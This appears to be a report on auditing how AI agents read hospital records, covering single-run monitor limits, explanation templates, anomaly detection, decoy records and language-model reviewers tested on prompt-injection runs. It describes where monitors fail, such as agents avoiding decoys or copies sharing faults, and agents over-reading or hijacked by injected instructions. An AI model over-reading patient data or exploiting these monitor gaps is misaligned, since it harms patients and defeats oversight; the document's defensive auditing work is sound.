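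For a task such as "find out why this patient keeps missing appointments", nobody could list all the states, let alone decide how much a look at the patient's old addresses is worth. In the X-ray example, changing one value from 12 to 14 turned a violation into a sensible referral. In an open-ended task, a reviewer would have to guess dozens of such values, and could justify or condemn almost any read by guessing differently.

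Minimum scope is therefore the practical substitute, because listing the data a task requires takes no probabilities or rewards. Where the organisation already has a fixed workflow, a reviewer can also replay the log against it. The planning theory still helps reviewers avoid overclaiming. They can conclude that the task did not need a read outside the scope, but only that the task could explain a read inside it.

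### When one run is not enough

The blue and green advertisements pass an audit of any single visit, because an auditor can detect the use of gender only by comparing two visits. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about such cases for AI agents.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may share when the user is free or busy, but not why. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. In one run, a busy slot elsewhere in the calendar is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run, the only change is that the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

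Both offers are truthful and within the permission. A reviewer who reads either run in full will find no step to object to, but comparing the two shows that the reason for the busy slot changed the offer. If the assistant did this regularly, a colleague who knew its habits could infer from the offer that an interview was taking place.

Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a condition on any two runs, t and t′:

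low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In this formula, low is the user's request and any other ordinary input, and hi is the sensitive context. D selects the part of that context that the purpose allows the agent to use, here the free and busy times. obs is the message the agent sends, and α selects the features of the message that matter, such as which slots it offers. If two runs have the same request and the same permitted information, the agent must disclose the same things in both.

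The proof is short.

1. A single run compared with itself always has the same disclosure, so no run can break the rule alone.
2. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore pass every run.
3. Such a monitor catches no violations at all.

This result holds however capable the monitor is. It follows almost directly from a rule about pairs, and Pandey and colleagues say its ingredients are decades old. It means a reviewer has no reason to search a single trajectory for the step at which the secret got out.

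The theorem concerns how data influenced a disclosure, so it doesn't apply to over-reads, which are events in a single log. If the letter agent opened an employee's record, the reviewer can see that without a second run.

The theorem also assumes that the monitor raises no false alarms, but a review can tolerate some. A hospital could flag every run in which an assistant opened the reasons for busy slots before it proposed a time. This would catch all such leaks but also flag many innocent runs, and that may be acceptable when a flag leads only to a closer look. Giving the assistant a tool that returns only free and busy times is better still. Pandey and colleagues note that an agent cannot leak the reasons if it writes its message from the permitted information alone.

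#### Comparing runs in practice

A reviewer who needs to know whether forbidden data influenced a message can compare two runs. Pandey and colleagues tested this with nine language models as reviewers, on ten scenarios run three times each. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine detected the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. When the same models saw the steps of a single run one at a time, eight never objected, and the ninth objected in 3 of 30 trials, not much more often than in harmless runs.

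The difference is large, but the scenarios were short and all of one kind. The score counts only the violations a model caught, so a model that objected to every pair would also have reached 30. A hospital that wanted to use a model this way would need to test it on harmless pairs as well.

Pandey and colleagues then checked whether a real agent leaks this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the scheduling task 80 times, with the free and busy times fixed and only the hidden reason changed. They found no leak in any run, which puts the true rate for that task below 3.7% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence about one model on one task, but little evidence about other models or tasks.

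The initial analysis seemed to show a clear leak, but when the researchers read the messages, they found that the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their program had picked up an incidental difference in wording. A reviewer should therefore decide which differences matter before making comparisons, and then read the messages.

For the patient whose record mentions depression, the reviewer could make two copies of the record in a test system and delete that entry from one. The agent would write the letter perhaps 40 times from each copy, and the reviewer would compare a feature chosen beforehand, such as whether the letter offers a telephone call. One pair of letters would not be enough, because an agent with some randomness will vary its wording even when the record is the same. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with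 certainty for every possible agent, so the result is always statistical.

A consistent difference would show that the entry tends to influence the agent's letters, but not that it influenced the particular letter this patient received. Nobody could run this comparison on the nurse, who cannot forget the entry and write the letter again. Running it on the agent requires the same model version, instructions and tools as the original run, so the operator must have kept them.

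## Which reads can be explained from records the organisation already holds?

Hospitals can find a plausible reason for most of their staff's reads in data they already hold, such as appointments and prescriptions. In a 2011 study at the University of Michigan, Fabbri and LeFevre explained over 94% of one day's log entries this way. But most of those entries came from people returning to a record they had already opened. An explanation also shows only that a reason existed. The method needs changes to work for AI agents, because they have no appointments of their own.

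### A path from the patient to the reader

Staff usually have a reason to open a patient's record, and Fabbri and LeFevre observed that evidence of that reason is often stored elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Dr Dave opens Alice's record on the day she has an appointment with him, the appointment record explains the read, so nobody has to question him or make him type a reason.

An explanation template is a query that searches the whole log for one kind of reason. This one, slightly adapted, finds every read in which the patient had an appointment with the person who opened the record:

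```
SELECT Log.Entry, Log.Patient, Log.User, Appointments.Date
FROM Log, Appointments
WHERE Appointments.Patient = Log.Patient
  AND Appointments.Doctor = Log.User
```

The first condition links the patient to an appointment, and the second links the appointment to the reader. Every template must form an unbroken path like this from the patient to the reader. "Alice had an appointment with another doctor" does not explain Dave's read, because the path never reaches Dave.

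A program can turn each result into a sentence, such as "Alice had an appointment with Dave on 3 January". Fabbri and LeFevre wanted patients to be able to read these sentences in an online portal, next to the list of people who had opened their records. They also wanted a template to give a yes-or-no answer for each read, because they thought people would find probabilities hard to interpret.

The query above has no condition on the date, so an appointment in January would also explain a read in April. A hospital could add a time limit, but a tight one would wrongly flag some reads. Fabbri told Healthcare IT News, in *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, that a doctor may see a patient and write the note 24 hours later. A reviewer who checks for the note on the same day won't find it.

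### How a program finds templates

An administrator writing all the templates by hand would probably miss some of the reasons why staff open records, so Fabbri and LeFevre's program searches for templates that explain many reads. In the Michigan test, it kept only templates that explained at least 1% of log entries, a share called the template's support.

1. The program starts with the links that lead away from the patient, for example from the patient in the log to the same patient in the appointment table.

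2. It counts the log entries that fit each link and drops any link below the threshold.

3. It extends each remaining path by one link, perhaps from the appointment to the doctor, and counts again.

4. When a path arrives at the reader, the program saves it as a template.

5. At a maximum length the search stops, and an administrator reviews the results.

Dropping a path early is safe because an extra condition can only reduce the number of entries that fit.

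A template's support is the share of reads in a log that it explains. In a log with two reads, Dave opens the records of Alice, who had an appointment with him, and Bob, who had one with Dr Mike, who works in Dave's department. The appointment template explains only the first read, so its support is 50%. A longer template that also links the patient's doctor to others in the same department explains both reads, so its support is 100%. But it would also explain a read of Bob's record by anyone else in the department.

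The program found 277 templates in six days of the Michigan log, which Fabbri and LeFevre considered few enough for an administrator to check by hand. They also ran the search on three individual days, and 253 templates appeared every time.

### Who works with whom

Patients usually book appointments with a doctor, so the appointment doesn't explain why a nurse also opened the record. Michigan's department list didn't link the nurse to the doctor, because the hospital gave doctors and nurses different department codes even when they worked together. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred who worked together from the log, assuming that people who open the same patients' records are probably colleagues.

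A shared patient is stronger evidence when few other people opened the record. If n people opened it, each pair of them gets 1/n² for that patient, and the program adds up these amounts over all the patients the two have in common:

strength of the link between two people = sum of 1/n² over the patients they share

Suppose only Ann and Carl opened one patient's record, and only Ann, Carl and Beth opened a second patient's record. The link between Ann and Carl has a strength of 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.36. Ann and Beth share only the second patient, so their link has a strength of 1/9, or about 0.11. A clustering program then divides the staff into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

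In the Michigan log it found 33 top-level groups and divided them into smaller ones. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students on rotation there that week. Since students move on, a hospital would have to update the groups regularly. Fabbri and LeFevre judged the groups from their members' department codes, because the data had no names and they could not check systematically who worked together.

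### What remained unexplained at Michigan

The Michigan log had about 4.5 million entries from one week, counting both reads and writes. They came from about 12,000 staff and involved about 124,000 patients.

| Entries tested | Templates | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | Appointment, visit or document with the reader, or an earlier access by the same person | 90% |
| All entries on day seven | The same, plus inferred working groups | Over 94% |
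| First accesses only | Appointment, visit or document with the reader | About 11% |
| First accesses on day seven | Templates found by the program, including groups | 73% |

If the 94% held for the whole week, up to 270,000 entries would remain unexplained.

The 90% in the first row mostly reflects repeat accesses. The log had about 500,000 distinct pairs of a staff member and a patient, so only about that many entries were someone's first access to a patient's record that week. The other 4 million, or 89% of the log, were repeats. The template for earlier accesses explains all of these automatically, whatever the reason for the first access.

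The 73% for first accesses is a better measure of the method. The improvement over 11% came partly from working groups and partly from data on laboratory tests, medication and radiology. Fabbri and LeFevre added that data after seeing how many unexplained accesses came from departments that advise the rest of the hospital. If the same rate applied all week, about 135,000 pairs would still need review. At five minutes per pair, about 280 full-time reviewers would need a week to check them.

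Most of these unexplained accesses were probably innocent. The departments with the most included anaesthesiology, the paging service and a nursing team that helps with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. The data did not record why each nurse on that team had treated a patient.

In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, Fabbri and Lefevre (2013) tried to fill more of these gaps with patients' diagnoses. For example, a leukaemia diagnosis could help explain why a member of a cancer department's staff opened a record, even if no appointment named that staff member. This kind of link is useful but broad, since it could connect everyone in the department with every leukaemia patient.

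When many reads remain unexplained, reviewers may miss improper ones. OIPC's *H2018 IR 01* (2018), a report by the privacy regulator in Alberta, Canada, describes a health authority employee who improperly opened the records of more than 12,000 people between 2004 and 2015. The authority monitored its logs but missed this. It attributed the failure partly to the size of its workforce and partly to the number of possible problems that log reviews produced, each of which needed individual follow-up.

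Fabbri later founded a company, Maize Analytics, to sell this kind of auditing. In a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), the company advertises that its product filters out 95–99% of accesses. A grant listing on Grantome describes a continuation of the research at a health system that logs about a billion accesses a year. Even if the company's best figure held there, about 10 million accesses would remain each year, or about 27,000 a day.

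### How often does a template explain a read by accident?

To test this, Fabbri and LeFevre created a fake log as large as the real one by pairing staff and patients at random. They combined the two logs and measured precision, the share of explained accesses that were real:

precision = real accesses explained ÷ all accesses explained

The top-level working groups had a precision of about 93% with data on appointments, visits and documents, but this fell to 66% when Fabbri and LeFevre added laboratory, medication and radiology data. At 66%, the templates explain about one fake access for every two real ones. The extra data left fewer accesses unexplained, but it also made accidental explanations much more common, at least with groups this large.

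Random pairs are also an easy test, because a curious employee doesn't choose patients at random. They may look up a colleague or someone on their own ward, who is more likely to have some innocent link to them. OIPC's *H2017 IR 02* (2017) describes a case in which an Alberta hospital manager reported a possible breach involving a patient in the emergency department. An audit found that 160 of the department's employees had accessed the patient's information. A template based on "works in the department that treated the patient" would have explained the access by all 160.

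### Rules that look for a suspicious link

Hospitals also search for links that make a read look suspicious. UNC Health Care's training document *EPIC Access Monitoring* (2018) lists reads of records belonging to co-workers, relatives, celebrities and people who live in the same building as the employee. The hospital system also watches staff who have violated patients' privacy before. Its software finds these reads by combining the access log with personnel data, according to UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record*.

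Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, tested auditing rules on 8 million accesses from one week at a large health system. Some flags came up more often than they had expected in theory. Five simple clinical reasons explained 16–43% of the flagged accesses.

A hospital that treated every family or co-worker flag as misconduct would therefore accuse many people who were doing their jobs. The 57–84% that remained is not a rate of misuse either, because five reasons can't cover everything hospital staff do. The simplest Michigan templates left about 89% of first accesses unexplained.

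These rules are more useful for deciding which unexplained reads to examine first. In an example from Imprivata's *Connecting the dots* (2026), a children's nurse opens the record of an adult who is not assigned to her unit and is a close relative of one of her co-workers. A reviewer would do well to start with a read like this, because the only link between the nurse and the patient is a suspicious one.

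### A reason existed, but was it the reason?

The main objection to templates is that a link shows that a legitimate reason existed but not that the reader acted on it. If a nurse's former husband has an appointment at her clinic, the appointment would count as an explanation for her opening his record, even if she only wanted his new address. The theory of purpose has the same limit, since identical reads can serve different purposes.

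Fabbri and LeFevre present their method as a way to reduce the number of accesses someone has to examine. They expect some accesses to remain unexplained, and patients who find one of these suspicious can ask the hospital to investigate. This only partly answers the objection, because the nurse's read has an explanation and would not be among the unexplained accesses.

Without a filter, hospitals mostly rely on complaints and celebrity cases. A hospital that uses one can still check some of the explained reads. UNC Health Care includes random checks in its monitoring, and its rules for relatives and neighbours could also be applied to explained reads. For human staff this approach seems worthwhile, though the filter is least likely to catch people who misuse the records of patients they really do treat.

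### Replaying the log against the workflow

Templates check each read separately. Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011), in *Purpose Control*, proposed linking the purpose to a model of how the organisation works. A program can then replay the log against the model, going through the entries in order and checking whether each one fits a permitted next step. A hypothetical model for the letter agent might have four steps.

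1. Read the booking list.

2. Query the two laboratory values for the next patient on the list.

3. Write and save that patient's letter.

4. Return to step 2, or stop if no patients are left.

Suppose the agent has just saved its twelfth letter, and the next log entry shows it opening the hospital employee's record. The model allows only a laboratory query for the thirteenth patient at this point, so the program flags the read. A loosely written template could have explained the same read if the employee happened to have an appointment somewhere in the hospital.

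Replay also catches reads of the right record at the wrong time. If the agent reopens the twelfth patient's laboratory values after saving the letter, the appointment still explains the read, but the workflow has no step for it at that point.

This method works only where the organisation can describe the workflow in advance, so it suits the letters better than an open-ended task. The model also needs a step for each sensible exception. For example, if the agent checks a patient's previous kidney result because the new one looks wrong, the program flags the check until someone adds it to the model. But each added step gives the agent another way to make a needless read without being flagged.

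### Templates for the letter agent

Fabbri and LeFevre's templates end at the person who opened the record. When an agent opens the record, that person is missing or misleading, as the letter agent's 46 records show.

| Template | Records it explains |
|---|---|
| The patient had an appointment with the reader | None, because the agent has no appointments |
| The patient had an appointment with anyone | The 40 booked patients, plus any of the other six who had one |
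| The patient was on the booking list for the task | The 40 booked patients |
| The patient was on the list, and the read returned only the two laboratory values | 30 |
| The reader has opened this record before | None at first, but all 46 if the agent opens them again |

Like the nurse's request, the third template doesn't restrict the fields. An appointment can explain why the agent opened a record but not how much of it the agent needed, so the fourth template also compares the fields returned with the minimum scope.

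#### Through the task and the person who asked

A template for the agent has to link the read to a task and the task to the person who requested it. If the hospital's tables have the necessary columns, the query could look like this:

```
SELECT Log.Entry, Log.Patient, Tasks.Task, Tasks.Requester
FROM Log, Tasks, Staff, Bookings
WHERE Tasks.Task = Log.Task
  AND Staff.Person = Tasks.Requester
  AND Bookings.Clinic = Staff.Clinic
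  AND Bookings.Date = Tasks.Clinic_date
  AND Bookings.Patient = Log.Patient
```

The path runs from the patient to a booking, then to the clinic, the nurse who works there, her task and the read. If the path left out the task, a booking could explain a read that the agent made for a different job, such as chasing an unpaid bill. If it left out the nurse, someone in another department could request the letters and the query would still explain every read.

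Linking a read to the nurse alone is not enough either. If the agent works under her login, the ordinary staff templates treat its reads as hers, and her working group may connect her with every patient at the clinic. If she asked about 40 patients and the agent read the values of 400, the templates could still explain every read.

The hospital should run the query on the booking list as it stood when the task began. Otherwise a patient who cancels later may disappear from the list, leaving a proper read unexplained.

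The read of the relative's record should stay flagged. The clinic note explains how the agent found the relative, but it doesn't show that the letter required anything from the record.

#### Why an earlier read is a poor excuse

The template for earlier accesses makes some sense for a doctor, who may treat the same patient for years, but the letter agent's task ends when it has written the letters. If the agent opens the employee's record on Monday and again on Tuesday, Monday's improper read would count as an explanation for Tuesday's. This can happen within minutes if the agent first looks up the employee's name and then opens the full record. If several agents share an account, one agent's mistaken read could also explain a read by another.

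At Michigan, this template covered about 4 million of the 4.5 million entries. A hospital that used it on agents could report a very high share of explained reads and learn almost nothing. A safer rule would accept a repeat only if it occurred within the same task as the first read and the first read had its own explanation. Repeats of an unexplained read would then be grouped under the same flag, so the reviewer would have one case to examine.

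#### When the agent creates its own explanation

One of the Michigan templates explains a read if the reader produced a document for that patient. The letter agent routinely produces such documents. If it confused two patients with the same surname and wrote to the wrong one, the template would treat the mistaken read as explained. An agent that can add appointments could cause the same problem without any intent to deceive.

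The reviewer should exclude any link that the agent created. Records that other people entered late can still count, since doctors, for example, often write their notes afterwards.

Agents can also distort the inferred working groups. An agent that writes letters for ten clinics shares patients with the staff of all ten, so the program might put it in a group whose appointments explain almost anything it reads. The agent also weakens the links between people. If only two nurses opened a patient's record, that patient adds 1/4 to the link between them, but only 1/9 if the agent opened it too. It would be better to leave agents out when inferring the groups.

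The search for frequent templates has a related weakness, because it assumes that common reads are mostly proper. Reads made out of an employee's curiosity are usually too rare to produce a template, but an agent can repeat the same mistake on every run. Four of the letter agent's 46 records, or about 9%, belong to people who share a surname with a booked patient. If the administrator let the program link patients by surname, "has the same surname as a booked patient" would easily pass the 1% threshold. Whoever approves templates needs to reject this one, even if it explains many reads.

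The hospital also needs to apply its rules for relatives, co-workers and neighbours to the person who assigned the task. If the nurse asks the agent to open her neighbour's record, a rule that compares the patient's address with the reader's won't flag the read unless the hospital uses the nurse's address, because the agent has no neighbours.

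## Can statistics or a language model pick out suspicious reads?

Statistics and language models can both help reviewers prioritize suspicious reads, but neither can reliably decide whether a read was improper. Statistical methods, which look for unusual reads, worked moderately well in tests on hospital staff but suit agents badly. A language model can compare a read with the stated purpose, but researchers have tested this mostly on agents hijacked by an attacker, and much less on agents that simply read too much.

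### How anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection scores how far a read, or a day of reads, departs from a baseline of normal reading for one person or a peer group, such as the nurses on a ward. It flags scores above a threshold. If the nurses at a clinic usually open 30 to 50 records a shift, a nurse who opens 400 will get a high score, but one who opens 40, including her neighbour's, will probably get a low score.

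Counting records misses that neighbour, so Chen, Nyemba and Malin (2012), in *Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems*, looked at which staff share patients. Their program, CADS, groups staff who open the same records and flags people who fit poorly into any group. It needs no labelled examples of misuse, which hospitals rarely have. Chen and colleagues tested it on three months of real hospital logs with simulated insiders added.

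CADS scores a person, so a nurse with 500 proper reads and one improper read would still fit her community. Scoring a single read is harder, but a related method does it by taking everyone who opened one patient's record, removing one person, and recalculating how similar the others' reading habits are. If the similarity rises sharply, the removed person's read looks out of place.

Researchers often rate such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen improper read scores higher than a randomly chosen proper one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the related method reached about 0.65 when a simulated insider opened one random record and about 0.9 when the insider opened 30. The letter example is the harder case because it involves an improper read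 of only one employee's record.

A neural network can also learn the baseline. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each log entry into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the entry from them. It rebuilds familiar patterns more accurately than unusual ones, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. In a test set of 2,000 entries, it caught 106 of 113 anomalies and raised 9 false alarms.

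Those figures are excellent, but the log was entirely synthetic. Iqbal and colleagues generated it for 50 fictitious users and planted the anomalies themselves, for example by giving a user the wrong department or 10 to 50 extra records. Neither sign would appear if a nurse opened the record of one neighbour who was a patient on her own ward.

The threshold also suited the test set unusually well. Iqbal and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of errors in the training data, so it flags roughly the strangest 5% of entries. In the test set, 5.7% of entries were anomalies. A hospital that applied this rule to its own log would flag about 5% of reads no matter how few were improper. Iqbal and colleagues estimate that anomalies typically make up less than 1% of entries in real systems. At that rate, at least four in five flags would be wrong.

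### What breaks when agents do the reading

Comparing users with their peers works because colleagues behave more or less independently. If one nurse looks up her neighbours' records, she stands out from the other nurses. Copies of an agent share a model, instructions and tools, so they also share faults. If a hospital runs 20 copies of the letter agent and each opens the full record of every fourth patient, none gets a high score because they all match. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with human users, in which simulated insiders became harder to detect as their number grew.

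A model update can change how every copy of an agent reads data at once. A detector trained on the old version may then flag thousands of harmless reads. Iqbal and colleagues suggest retraining regularly on recent entries, which makes sense when staff change their habits gradually. But if the new version of an agent reads more than it should, retraining makes that excess part of the detector's baseline.

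The operator at least knows when it installed the update, whereas a hospital gets no notice when a nurse's habits change. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same test tasks and compare their reads before the new version opens any real records.

Speed and volume are also much weaker signals for agents than for people. A nurse who opened 46 records within a few minutes at three in the morning would deserve a closer look, but the letter agent may do this every night. A better baseline is what the task requires, which here is one record per booked patient and two fields from each. In the example, the agent opened 46 records for 40 patients, and ten of those records came back with all 64 fields.

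These ratios would stand out if most earlier runs had been clean. The comparison may work even better for agents than for people, because a program that repeats one narrow task varies less than a nurse does. But a one-off task, such as finding out why a patient keeps missing appointments, may have no comparable runs.

### Rare misuse and common over-reads

Most of a good detector's flags can still be wrong. Suppose a hospital's agents make 1,000,000 reads, of which 100 are improper. The detector catches 95% of the improper reads and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. It raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones, so less than 1% of its flags are correct.

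The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of reads that are improper, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of proper reads that it wrongly flags. This share of correct flags is also called precision.

Over-reads may be far more common than deliberate misuse, judging by the tests of Zhang and colleagues. The second column below uses an assumed over-read rate of one fifth of all reads. The last row allows five minutes per flag.

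| | Rare misuse | Common over-reads |
|---|---|---|
| All reads | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reads the detector should flag | 100 | 200,000 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 190,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 8,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 96% |
| Time to review every flag | 841 hours | 16,500 hours |

When misuse is rare, catching more of it hardly improves the list of flagged reads, since perfect detection would add only five correct flags. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more, but it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 proper reads, for half of the flags to be correct. The autoencoder's false-alarm rate on synthetic data was about 0.5%, which would still leave about 98% of the flags wrong.

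When over-reads are common, almost every flag is correct, but reviewing them all would take eight people about a year. Most of these flags don't need separate investigations. If one badly worded instruction makes an agent request every field, correcting that instruction resolves thousands of flags at once. A reviewer can group flags by agent version, tool and query, and examine a few from each group.

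### Choosing what to examine

A reviewer with time for only 50 cases needs a ranking more than a threshold. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database* describes a system for a company whose 5,500 or so users performed about 5.5 million actions a day. The system ranked "user-days", each covering everything one person did in a day. On two months of real data, it achieved a lift of 65 for the top 50, meaning threats were 65 times as common there as among all user-days. If one user-day in 1,000 were a threat, the top 50 would contain about three.

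Because the most unusual reads are not always the most harmful, a reviewer can rank cases by the chance that a read was improper multiplied by the harm it could do. A 5% chance that an agent needlessly opened someone's psychiatric notes may then rank above a certainty that it needlessly read a postcode. In the letter example, the employee's record would probably come first, followed by those of the relative and the four namesakes, with the ten full-record reads grouped as one case. Someone at the hospital has to set the harm values, ideally before seeing who is on the list.

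#### Random samples

A ranking gives the reviewer no information about the reads below the cutoff. For that, the reviewer needs a random sample of all reads, drawn after the agent has finished. If a fifth of reads are over-reads, an estimate from a sample of 1,000 will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate. But if only one read in 10,000 is improper, a sample of that size has a 90% chance of containing none.

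Flags can also yield an estimate if the reviewer knows the detector's error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines what language-model judges miss in agents that handle transactions, recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

For the common over-reads in the table, this gives (19.8% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 20%, which is correct. It also gives the correct answer for the rare misuse, but only if the hospital knows f almost exactly. If the hospital believed f was 1.01% when it was really 1%, the estimate would fall from 100 improper reads to below zero.

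#### Decoy records

Decoy records are better suited to rare misuse. The hospital creates a fictitious patient who has no appointments, bills or test orders. No ordinary task needs this record, so any read of it is almost certainly an over-read. A decoy with the same surname as a booked patient would catch the letter agent's careless searches, and a fictitious employee would catch reads of staff records.

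A decoy detects only the kind of read it is designed to attract. An agent that recognises a fake record may also avoid it and still open a real one. The hospital has to keep decoys out of its statistics and stop agents from scheduling operations for them.

### Language models as reviewers

A language-model reviewer receives the stated purpose and the trajectory, and judges whether the agent's actions fit the purpose. It can flag a read that all 20 copies of an agent make, because it compares the read with the task rather than with usual behavior.

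Copty and colleagues devised the Intent Profile, a structured description of what a deployed agent is for, and tested whether such reviewers do better with one. Their first test used 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents. Before the agent acted, a model had to sort each interaction into one of four classes: benign, out of scope (an innocent request outside the agent's job), abusive (a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something else) or malicious (an attack).

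They measured the results with macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four classes, so a model can't score well by ignoring a difficult one. The model scored 45% when given the agent's policies and configuration as raw text, and 79% when the same information was organised into an Intent Profile. Most of the difference came from out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%. Without the profile, the model mostly labelled these requests as benign.

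This suggests that operators should give a reviewer a structured purpose instead of policy documents. But sorting requests cannot reveal the letter agent's 16 over-reads, because the agent made all of them while carrying out the nurse's benign request.

#### Ten thousand completed runs

The second test comes closer to an after-the-fact review. Copty and colleagues used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle e-mail, travel, banking and workplace messages. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agents read, then checks whether an agent carried them out. The test produced 10,536 usable runs, and the attack succeeded in 2,480 of them. Each reviewer scored every run from 0 to 1. Precision and recall below count a score of at least 0.5 as a flag.

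| Reviewer | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the run without context about the agent | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Also sees the agent's raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| AlignmentCheck, an existing tool that compares the run with the user's request | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Also sees the Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

The Intent Profile ranked runs best, as measured by AUROC, which in this test is the chance that a run with a successful attack scored higher than one without. At the 0.5 threshold, however, AlignmentCheck raised far fewer false alarms. The figures imply it wrongly flagged about 1% of runs without a successful attack, compared with about 9% for the profile-based reviewer. A different threshold could change this, and Copty and colleagues report that the profile does particularly well at low false-alarm rates. An operator would have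 to choose the threshold using its own data.

These runs test whether a reviewer can detect hijacking by injected instructions, not whether it can detect over-reading. If an agent ignored the attacker but opened every file in the mailbox, the run would count as acceptable. Only 97 runs contained no attack, so an operator can also learn little from the results about how many false alarms to expect from ordinary work.

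The cost may be manageable. Copty and colleagues consider a large model too expensive to run on every trajectory, but an operator needs to build each agent's profile only once, unless the agent's configuration or policies change. They expect a smaller, faster model could do the routine checks but have not yet tested this.

### AudAgent: checking data against a privacy policy

AudAgent (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) runs on a user's own device and checks an agent against the provider's privacy policy in four steps. It uses language models only to interpret the policy and leaves the checking to ordinary software.

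1. Several language models read the policy separately. For each type of data, they extract when the agent may collect it, what it may use it for, who may receive it and how long anyone may keep it. A program compares their answers by meaning and keeps the majority version.

2. As the agent works, a program called Presidio examines the data going in and out and labels anything sensitive, such as a US Social Security number.

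3. AudAgent connects these labels to the policy's terms through a graph of broader and narrower categories. If the policy mentions "location information", for example, the graph can show that GPS coordinates belong to it.

4. State machines built from the policy track what happens to the data. Each permitted action leads to another valid state, while a forbidden one, such as sending the data to an unlisted company, counts as a violation. The user sees it on a live display.

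Using AudAgent, Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies have no explicit safeguard for highly sensitive data such as Social Security numbers. Many agents, including some built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process such numbers through third-party tools. AudAgent blocked these operations even where the policy did not forbid them. These findings do not measure how often AudAgent makes mistakes.

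Zheng and colleagues built AudAgent for live use, so that users could step in before data leave the device. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) points out that an auditor can also use any live monitor to check a log afterwards, by running it on the first entry, then on the first two, and so on.

The main limitation for over-reads is that a privacy policy covers types of data, not the needs of a task. If a hospital's policy allows laboratory results to be used for treatment, AudAgent would have no basis for flagging the letter agent when it opens a namesake's results. Sensitive data is also hard to detect when nothing in the text looks like a name or number. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested ways to remove needless personal data from tool calls in 60 scenarios. Removing what a standard detector found cut the paper's measure of exposure by only 27.6%, partly because the detector missed sensitive facts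 that the text implied.

### Can a model recognise a needless read?

*AgentRaft* (2026) describes a system in which several language models vote on whether each field was strictly necessary for a tool to do its job. The system reports any field that the tool didn't strictly need and the user didn't intend to share. It checks data that an agent passes on, but an operator could apply the same test to data that an agent reads.

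*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports error rates from a simulated refund desk. The test altered correct runs to create 300 faulty ones, each with a single fault. In 50 of these, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. This second lookup is a needless read, but milder than opening a stranger's record because the agent had already seen the order.

When a 14-billion-parameter model was given only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in the four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults, including the 50 needless lookups, and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

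The model's instructions mattered as well as the data it saw. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply, it caught 6 of the 50 needless lookups. A hospital that asks its reviewer only whether the 40 letters are correct should not expect it to report the 16 over-reads.

Planted faults in a fixed six-step procedure are easier to find than the faults agents make themselves. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 new runs. The reviewer caught only 6 of the 13 runs that software checks found faulty. It also flagged 4 of the other 47, although each of those 4 contained a repeated call. The model is small and fairly old, so a current model would probably do better.

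Other tests of language-model judges have looked at what agents disclose. Guo and colleagues gave their judge a list of what the agent had to protect, and the judge agreed with human annotators on 46 of 50 tasks. Results were worse for the medical cases in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that remember earlier tasks. The judge found every violation that human reviewers found, but only 56% to 67% of its flags were correct. It tended to flag normal professional work, and most of its false alarms were about confidentiality. This is a problem in a hospital, where almost every proper read involves confidential data.

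#### What the error rates mean in practice

A test must include clean runs to show whether a reviewer can tell them from faulty ones. A smaller model in Mohammadi's test caught 99% of the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Even with no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share of flags that are correct could then be anywhere from 55% to 100%. To show that the false-alarm rate is below the 0.01% needed for rare misuse, an operator would need about 30,000 clean runs without a false alarm.

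A hospital can do a small version of this test itself by taking a correct run of the letter agent, adding a read of an employee's record to a copy, and giving both versions to the reviewer. A useful reviewer flags the altered copy and passes the original.

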